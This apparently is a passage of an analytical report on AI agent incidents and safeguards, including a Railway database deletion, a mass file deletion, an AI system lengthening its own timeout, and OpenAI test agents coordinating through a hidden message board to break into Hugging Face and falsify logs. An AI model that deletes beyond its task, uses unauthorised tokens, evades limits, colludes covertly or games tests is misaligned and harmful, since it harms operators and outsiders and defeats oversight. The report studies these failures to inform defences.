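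Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so Crane lost access to those too. The newest backup he could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

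Crane's post describes a partial outage. By the time he wrote it, his customers were working again from a three-month-old backup, with large gaps in their data. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) instead reported that systems were offline for more than 30 hours.

On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. The recovery came about two days after the deletion, although Crane says he had publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently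 in full".

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central event but disputes some of the other claims.

| Point | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The request | One call from the agent, with no confirmation step | Confirms the call and publishes the command |
| Duration | Nine seconds | Gives no duration |
| The token | Had full access, because Railway offered nothing narrower | Had access to the whole account; narrower tokens existed, but the choice wasn't obvious to users |
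| The backups | Deleted along with the volume | Looked unavailable in the dashboard; Railway also keeps emergency copies at another site |
| Recovery | Done within 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in | Agrees |

We therefore have only Crane's word for the nine seconds and for most of what we know about the task. Railway's records could show which request arrived, but not why the agent sent it. Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply, which stated that it had guessed, checked nothing and broken its rules. The reply is weak evidence about the cause because the model wrote it afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and it doesn't record how the agent made the decision.

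Railway changed its system within days. Until then, a volume deleted through the dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway now applies the same 48-hour delay to API deletions and delays the deletion of backups too. It also promised to clarify how much access each kind of token gives.

### Two cases with weaker evidence

In September 2026 an anonymous developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The post had disappeared by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the claim on 25 September. The developer's account is unusually specific, but it is the only source for the story.

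TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analysed stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well. The last one involved deleting an old test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to another place on the disk, in this case to the live files. The cleanup followed them and removed about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. It also destroyed the file contents stored in the local repository of Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files.

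In the other case, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported in October 2026 that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server, where the agent deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The channel TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

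TV4 disputes that an agent was responsible. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* traces the channel's statements. TV4 first spoke of a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted independently, and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup hadn't worked. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff declined to comment.

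Lindqvist's wording is consistent with an employee using an AI tool to clear the wrong folder, but TV4's later statement is not. The case can't count as a confirmed agent failure unless Aftonbladet's sources come forward or Mastiff explains what happened. Nobody disputes that the edit was lost and the backup failed, so the case is still useful for judging remedies.

### What a limit on time or steps would have saved

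If the developer's figures are right, the live files disappeared at a rate of

48,218 / 103 ≈ 468 files per second.

If the deletion ran at a steady rate, the run would still have deleted about 4,700 files under a ten-second limit. To keep the loss below 100 files, a controller would have had to stop the deletion after about a fifth of a second. These figures assume that the clock started with the deletion. A time limit normally starts with the run, and a limit of a few seconds would not have left time for the repairs.

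A step limit would have done no better. A language model can't write 468 separate commands a second, so the agent must have started a script or a command that worked through the folders by itself, which would have counted as only one step.

A single call did the damage at PocketOS, so a limit of one external action would have allowed it. A very low limit on all steps might have stopped the agent while it was still looking for a token, but it would also have stopped most useful work. Cutting the agent off after five of the nine seconds might not have helped, because the agent had already sent the request to Railway.

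Long runs can do much less harm. In the reported $47,000 loop, the agents supposedly talked to each other for eleven days, and the only known damage was the bill.

### Narrower permissions

A permission limits what an agent can do, however much time it has. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access to Railway. An account token covers everything a user owns, a workspace token covers one team's workspace, and a project token covers one project or one environment within it. The fourth kind lets outside applications ask the user for specific permissions.

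If the token at PocketOS had covered only the staging environment, Railway's system should have rejected a request to delete a production volume. But Crane had created the token to manage web domains, which probably included those of the live service. If so, that work would have needed a project token for the production environment, which might have allowed the same deletion, because Abdelwahab describes these tokens by where they apply and not by which operations they permit. Crane also wants tokens that can be restricted by operation. A token limited to changing domains could not have deleted the volume.

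The developer with the 48,000 files could have run the agent under a user account with permission to read the live files but not delete them. The instruction to leave the originals alone was only a stated limit. In the television case, if Aftonbladet's version is true, giving the supposed agent read-only access would have protected the edit.

Permissions help less when the task requires a deletion. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the loss at PocketOS, another Railway customer found that a database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached to it in the same place. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong one with `volumeDelete` and losing the production data it held. A token for this repair had to allow the deletion of a volume, and it would have prevented the mistake only if it had been limited to the other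 volume.

### Confirmation before a destructive call

Crane's main demand is that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. He suggests a text message, an email or typing the volume's name. Typing the name would add little protection, because an agent that can look up the name can also type it. An email works only if the agent has no access to the mailbox.

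A text message asking Crane to approve deleting a volume would probably have saved PocketOS's database. He hadn't asked for any deletion, so the request would have surprised him even if it hadn't mentioned production data.

In the other two cases with a known sequence of events, the person did want something deleted. The customer with two volumes would have confirmed the request unless the message showed which one was in use. The developer expected the agent to remove an old test copy, so a question about clearing the test folder would have sounded routine. A message giving the number of files could have revealed the mistake, because 55,550 is more than seven times the expected 7,300. The software would have needed a trial run that followed the junctions as the real cleanup did to get that number.

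### Deletion after a delay

A delay gives people time to notice a deletion that nobody questioned beforehand. In an earlier post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab shows a simplified version of the program that creates this delay. When somebody deletes a volume, the program marks it and schedules the data to be removed later. Railway emails the owner a link to restore the volume.

Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been long enough. His customers would still have lost access, but for minutes or hours instead of two days. The delay would also have helped the customer who chose the wrong volume and asked for help soon afterwards. We can't say whether it would have helped with the television edit, because the published reports don't include how long the loss went unnoticed.

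Delayed deletion can confuse users and agents. In a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon reported that a volume stayed in the list after its deletion and concluded that the command had failed. The user kept repeating it until Railway explained the waiting period. An agent could make the same mistake and try a different method, such as a database command that empties every table. The delay would not prevent that, because it applies only to deleting a volume, not the data inside it.

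A delayed deletion can also take effect after the run that requested it has ended. If the agent reaches its cutoff after an hour, the volume still disappears 47 hours later unless somebody cancels the request, so the operator needs a list of pending deletions when a run ends.

### A budget for irreversible effects

An operator can also count the damage an agent could do instead of its steps. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, which appeared in August 2026, does so with two of its six ceilings, those on irreversible effects and on cumulative blast radius:

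| Ceiling | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How many times agents can pass the task on |
| Cumulative blast radius | The total of the damage scores of the resources the agents use |
| Irreversible effects | Effects that nobody can undo |
| Sensitivity class | How confidential the data may be |
| Cross-domain composition | How far agents may combine actions from separate areas |
| Compute cost | Spending on computation |

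All six are enforced limits.

A ceiling on the number of irreversible effects would have blocked the PocketOS deletion only if it had been set to zero, because the deletion would have been the first such effect. The ceiling on blast radius takes the size of the damage into account. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if the score fits within the agent's remaining budget. If the ceiling is 0.5 and the agent has used 0.2, it can still reach a staging volume scored at 0.1, but not a production volume scored at 0.9.

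Muruaga adds a rule for human approval. The software calculates an impact score for each action a:

I(a) = w<sub>ρ</sub> · ρ(a) + w<sub>β</sub> · Bl(a) + w<sub>σ</sub> · Se(a).

Here ρ is the irreversibility of the action, Bl its blast radius and Se the sensitivity of the data, each between 0 and 1. The weights w set how much each matters. If the score exceeds a threshold, the action needs a single-use approval tied to that exact action, its details and the session.

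With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6, deleting a production volume with values of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.92, so the agent has to ask. If somebody has labelled the same volume as staging, the values become 1, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.46, and the deletion goes ahead.

Muruaga evaluated the whole system on 3,154 test cases. In one group, Muruaga assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model, and inserted the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate tool call. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. Muruaga credits the drop to a check that compares each action with the task declared at the start. That check is also the most relevant one to PocketOS, where nobody had declared a deletion.

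The results were worse for harm that takes only one action. In 510 cases from the InjecAgent test collection, 60.4% of such attacks still succeeded. Muruaga explains that the agent had permission to take these actions, and that stopping them requires examining the details of each call, which the system leaves to other software.

The system also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when the tests simulated a human who could approve actions and by 13.9 points when they didn't.

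These results provide little evidence about the budget itself. The attack benchmarks mainly tested the rules against dangerous combinations of actions and the check against the declared task. Muruaga tested the budget ceilings as part of a set of six conditions in 99 delegation scenarios, all of which had the expected outcome. This is evidence that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't show how much harm a ceiling on irreversible effects would prevent.

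This budget fails if an action bypasses it. The agent at PocketOS used a token from a file to send its request straight to Railway, so the deletion might never have passed through a gateway for its official tools. The operator has to close such routes, or at least keep powerful tokens off the machine.

### Deciding in advance what is irreversible

Somebody has to label actions as reversible or irreversible before the run starts, and the right label often depends on more than the type of action. For example, deleting a file is irreversible only if no other copy exists.

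In some cases, an action can't be correctly labeled reversible or irreversible on its own. Suppose a file has one backup. Deleting either copy is reversible, because it can be restored from the other, but deleting both loses the data. In the cleanup of the 48,000 files, the developer could likewise have restored the live files from Git if the cleanup hadn't also destroyed Git's stored contents.

Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how it is made. In April 2026, a Railway volume deleted through the dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but one deleted through the API could not. An operator who had read only the page about the dashboard would have wrongly labelled API deletions as reversible. Similarly, Claude Code's undo function covers changes the agent makes with its own editing tools, but not files it deletes, moves or copies with shell commands, according to *Yapay zeka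 ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi that cites the product's documentation.

Even the provider may not know whether a deletion can be reversed. In the thread from 13 April, a Railway employee called deletion through the API immediate and permanent. Two weeks later, Railway recovered PocketOS's volume, which had been deleted with the same command. We don't know whether Railway could also have recovered the earlier customer's data. The recovery didn't undo all the harm to PocketOS's customers, because the rental companies had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

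Written rules have the same gaps. In its explanation, the agent at PocketOS quoted a rule against destructive Git commands. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, though whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted to prohibit that too.

An operator can treat every unlisted action as irreversible, which is safe but leads to many refusals and requests for approval. Labeling an irreversible action as reversible is more dangerous, as the Atomix tests showed when misclassified actions got past the system. A practical rule for deletions is to count them as reversible only if a copy exists that the agent can't reach and somebody has recently restored data from it. Mastiff apparently had a backup system, but a "reversible" label based on its existence alone would have been wrong.

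### Whether the fault lay in the infrastructure

Many people blame these incidents on infrastructure and see the agent only as the trigger. The thread from 13 April best supports this view. The customer describes deleting the volume personally and mentions no AI agent, yet the command and the result were the same. Railway's staff treated the missing delay as documented behaviour, and the company removed the danger only after the PocketOS incident. Crane himself calls Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's, because they affect every customer with production data.

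Techzine gives the infrastructure an equally large role and points out that rules in prompts aren't enforceable controls. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) proposes changing the tool. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database software, and presents a version with the database reset command removed. Prisma has an interest in this diagnosis, just as Railway had an interest in Cooper's description of the agent as a "rogue customer AI".

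This reading is convincing about the remedy but less so about the cause. A delay or a narrow token works whatever the agent does, and Railway fixed the API without any change to Cursor or Claude. But the agent searched for a token that nobody had given it for the task, and used it on a volume it hadn't checked. A careless employee might do the same, but agents can repeat such a risk far more often. If one session in 10,000 leads to an error like this, a person who does ten sessions a year has a 0.1% chance of causing one in that year, while an operator who starts 50 agent runs a day has a chance of about 84%.

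Most operators can't change their provider's API, and no provider was involved in the case of the developer with the 48,000 files, but operators can still keep their own copies of their data. If PocketOS had stored a daily copy of its database with another company, under a password the agent couldn't find, it would have been missing at most one day of data, instead of three months' worth, while it waited for Railway.

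## Incidents that continued across runs or after a run ended

A run can stay within its limit while its work continues in a second copy of the program, in another agent's run, or on a stranger's computer. Each has happened, first in a small research project and later in tests at large AI laboratories.

### The AI Scientist and its time limit

In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run experiments and write papers about them. Its researchers said the system sometimes modified and launched its own execution script. Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes their description of two cases. In one run, the system edited the code to restart itself, and the script then kept calling itself. In another, the experiments hit the time limit, and the system tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster.

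In the first case, the number of processes grew until someone stopped them by hand. A time limit on each process would not have been enough, since every new copy starts with a full allowance, but a limit on the whole group would have stopped them.

In the second case, Sakana's wording doesn't show whether the attempt worked. In the code the company released, the AI Scientist edits an experiment script, while a separate program runs the script and enforces the timeout. The script also contains its own timing code. If the system changed only that code, the separate program's timeout still applied. But if an earlier version kept its only limit in the script, the system could have removed it.

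The remedy is to keep the limit where the agent can't change it. The wrapper proof assumes that the program can't write to the counter. An operator can meet this condition by running the timer as a separate process, under an account whose files the agent has no permission to edit. The agent would then fail to lengthen the timeout, whether it was trying to rescue a slow experiment or escape control.

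### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case so far involved far more agents. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Two reports dated 26 August describe the incident: METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

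The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. From 7 July the company started at least tens of thousands of runs, mostly without its products' safeguards. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

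OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. The two explanations overlap. In METR's rough classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring and 89 in solutions or other agents' records.

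Each run had its own budget. OpenAI had METR remove the exact sizes from METR's report, but some budgets were large enough for several days of work. OpenAI acknowledges that some agents could use far more reasoning tokens than its products allow. Neither report describes a budget that all the runs shared.

Small contributions from each run could add up to a large project. On average, an agent on the message board sent about

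70,000 / 1,200 ≈ 58

messages and files. A limit of 100 per run would have looked strict, yet it would have allowed 1,200 agents to send 120,000.

### What passed from one run to another

One run left its results on the message board, and other runs continued from them. The board served the same purpose as storage in a computation done in instalments.

| What a run left behind | What other runs did with it |
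|---|---|
| Notes on an unsolved task, 9 July | A new agent with the same task and a larger budget took over the work |
| 14 working Hugging Face access tokens, 10 July | Agents used such tokens to get into Hugging Face |
| A demonstration that Hugging Face's servers would disclose internal files, 11 July | Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined the attack |
| A signing key and related code, found on 19 July | Agents in a separate test, using a different model, regained administrator access to the package service |

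The first handover shows most clearly how a task can continue beyond one run's budget. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, a new agent with the same task and much more budget left introduced itself there. The first agent reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and sent it a file of notes. The newcomer then coordinated hundreds of other agents. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

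The first agent didn't have to start its successor, because OpenAI was launching new runs anyway. So neither banning child runs nor charging them to the parent's budget would have prevented the handover. A similar handover can happen in a nightly job whose limit resets each run, if each run can read what the last one wrote.

The board also preserved information that the runs lost. OpenAI's test environment sometimes reset an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it worked, and returned the agent to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. METR describes an agent that found its own messages there and had no memory of sending them. Some agents began to back up their notes on the board.

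Deleting the shared storage stopped the communication for only a few days. Agents had used an earlier message board in the same service. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the service and erased the messages, but agents were using a new board by the evening of 8 July. OpenAI explains that the research model had trained during a period when agents could already communicate this way, and that the training had rewarded such improvised channels. As a result, the model started every new run with a tendency to look for a channel.

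### Whether budgets played a part

Both reports link the incident to the size of the budgets. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to join the message board. Agents with difficult tasks were also more likely to join. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. METR adds that the agents could organize such ambitious projects because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of runs at once and some could continue for many days.

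Agents also considered budgets when dividing up the work. Some experiments on the test system were likely to ruin the task of the agent that tried them, so coordinators looked for volunteers with little budget left, since these had the least to lose. An agent near its cutoff could therefore be the one most willing to take a risk for the others, and was not necessarily less dangerous.

We don't know whether smaller budgets would have prevented the attack, because neither METR nor OpenAI reran the test with different ones. An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on 11 July, about 65 hours after the main board began. With a limit of 24 hours per run, the first agents to use the board would all have stopped by then. But OpenAI started further groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, and these could read what the earlier ones had written. Smaller budgets would probably have meant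 fewer agents on the board and slower progress.

Budgets don't seem to have ended the attack either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR suspects that an outside process killed them, because the agents hadn't discussed running out of budget at that point, but it couldn't find the cause. Others carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

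A shared budget would have capped the total work, but the cap might have been much too high. Suppose an operator plans 20,000 equal runs and sets one budget to cover them all. If 1,200 runs spend their whole share on an attack, they use only 6% of the budget, so total usage would not look unusual.

The operator also needs a way to stop the whole group, and someone has to decide to use it. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt all runs of a given test or type of agent. In hindsight, the company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

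### Effects that outlast the run

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs after a new alert on 19 July, but still had to clean up after them. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and shut down six groups of containers that agents had started. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

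When agents recovered the material on 19 July, most of the runs involved in the attack had been over for about a week. Their budgets were spent or cancelled, but the key they had left in storage still worked.

These effects were on OpenAI's own computers, where its staff could find and remove them. But in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a software package that a model had published during a test had run on 15 systems. Stopping the run doesn't remove such a package. Even if someone withdraws it from the distribution site, downloaded copies remain, and only the owners of the computers they are on can delete them.

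Budgets also don't measure most of the effect of such a publication. An action counter records one upload, whether the package later runs on one system or on a million. A shared budget doesn't count the copies either, because it doesn't track the systems they run on. The operator has to control the publication itself, for example by requiring a person's approval or by giving test agents a package site that outsiders can't reach.

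### How the risk adds up

An operator who starts many runs has to consider the chance that at least one goes wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published figures in August 2026 that allow a rough calculation of that chance. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a computer-security test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters.

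AISI counted 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July and states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Cyber Daily reports that AISI noticed the activity on 28 July and began investigating within an hour.

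The observed rate is 10/122, or about 8.2%. If every run has this probability p, and the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of n runs takes an unsanctioned action is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

For 30 runs, this gives

1 − (112/122)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.92.

So a rate that looks modest for one run makes an incident very likely over a month of daily runs. A limit on each run doesn't change this calculation unless it lowers p.

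The 92% figure depends on a rate that doesn't carry over to ordinary use. The sample is also small. Even if every run had the same probability, 10 cases in 122 would be compatible with a rate from about 4.5% to 14%, which would put the figure for 30 runs between 75% and 99%.

The probability of such an action also varied between runs. AISI tested seven models, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs that included these actions. If AISI had divided the runs equally, about 17 per model, the rate would be more than 50% for Mythos 5, about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five, compared with the average of 8.2% across all runs.

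The conditions were also unusual. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI thinks the factors that may have contributed include the disabled safeguards, the internet access, and the fact that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Neither Mythos 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale in the configuration that AISI tested.

Normal safeguards may lower the rate considerably. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the software and instructions of its products. If the rate in AISI's test fell by the same factor, the chance of an incident in 30 runs would be only about 2%. But it would reach 92% again after about 3,100 runs, or a month at 100 runs a day. This is only an illustration, because the two tests measured different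 behaviour. Ordinary use can also be riskier, for example when an agent has a company's passwords or can make payments.

The assumption that the runs are independent is just as doubtful. Suppose 30 runs share a fault that makes either all of them misbehave or none. At the same rate of 8.2% per run, the chance of at least one incident is then 8.2% instead of 92%, but any incident occurs in all 30 runs. Runs that use the same model, instructions and task may come close to this.

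When runs can communicate, one run can raise the probability p for the others, so no fixed value of p describes them. Before an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, about 20% of the agents on the message board had taken part in the attack. Within hours, the share had passed 90%. An operator who measured the rate in isolated runs would have seriously underestimated the rate among these agents.

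### What case reports can prove

In the attack on Hugging Face, work passed between separately limited runs that nobody had designed to cooperate. The proof about instalments had established only that such a chain is possible. The evidence that work passed between runs is strong, because METR had about 1,300 records of individual runs, covering more than 90% of the activity on the main board, and could trace nearly all of a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them.

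The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Like Khan's catalogue of budget overruns, this count can't show how often such incidents happen. Companies also have to notice and disclose an incident before anyone can count it.

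The details of the Hugging Face case are less certain than the main events. The records were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them, and the researchers warn that it made mistakes. In at least 96 of the records, agents had falsified the output of some commands. The falsifications METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed others. A log needs the same protection as a timer, because an operator can't reconstruct a run from a record that the agent could change.

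Causes are the hardest to establish because the large budgets, the impossible tasks, the shared storage and the model's training all occurred together. METR couldn't run the research model to separate their effects, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. METR wants outside investigators to have access to the models and their training data in future. Investigators could then repeat the tasks with small and large budgets, and with and without the notes from earlier runs.
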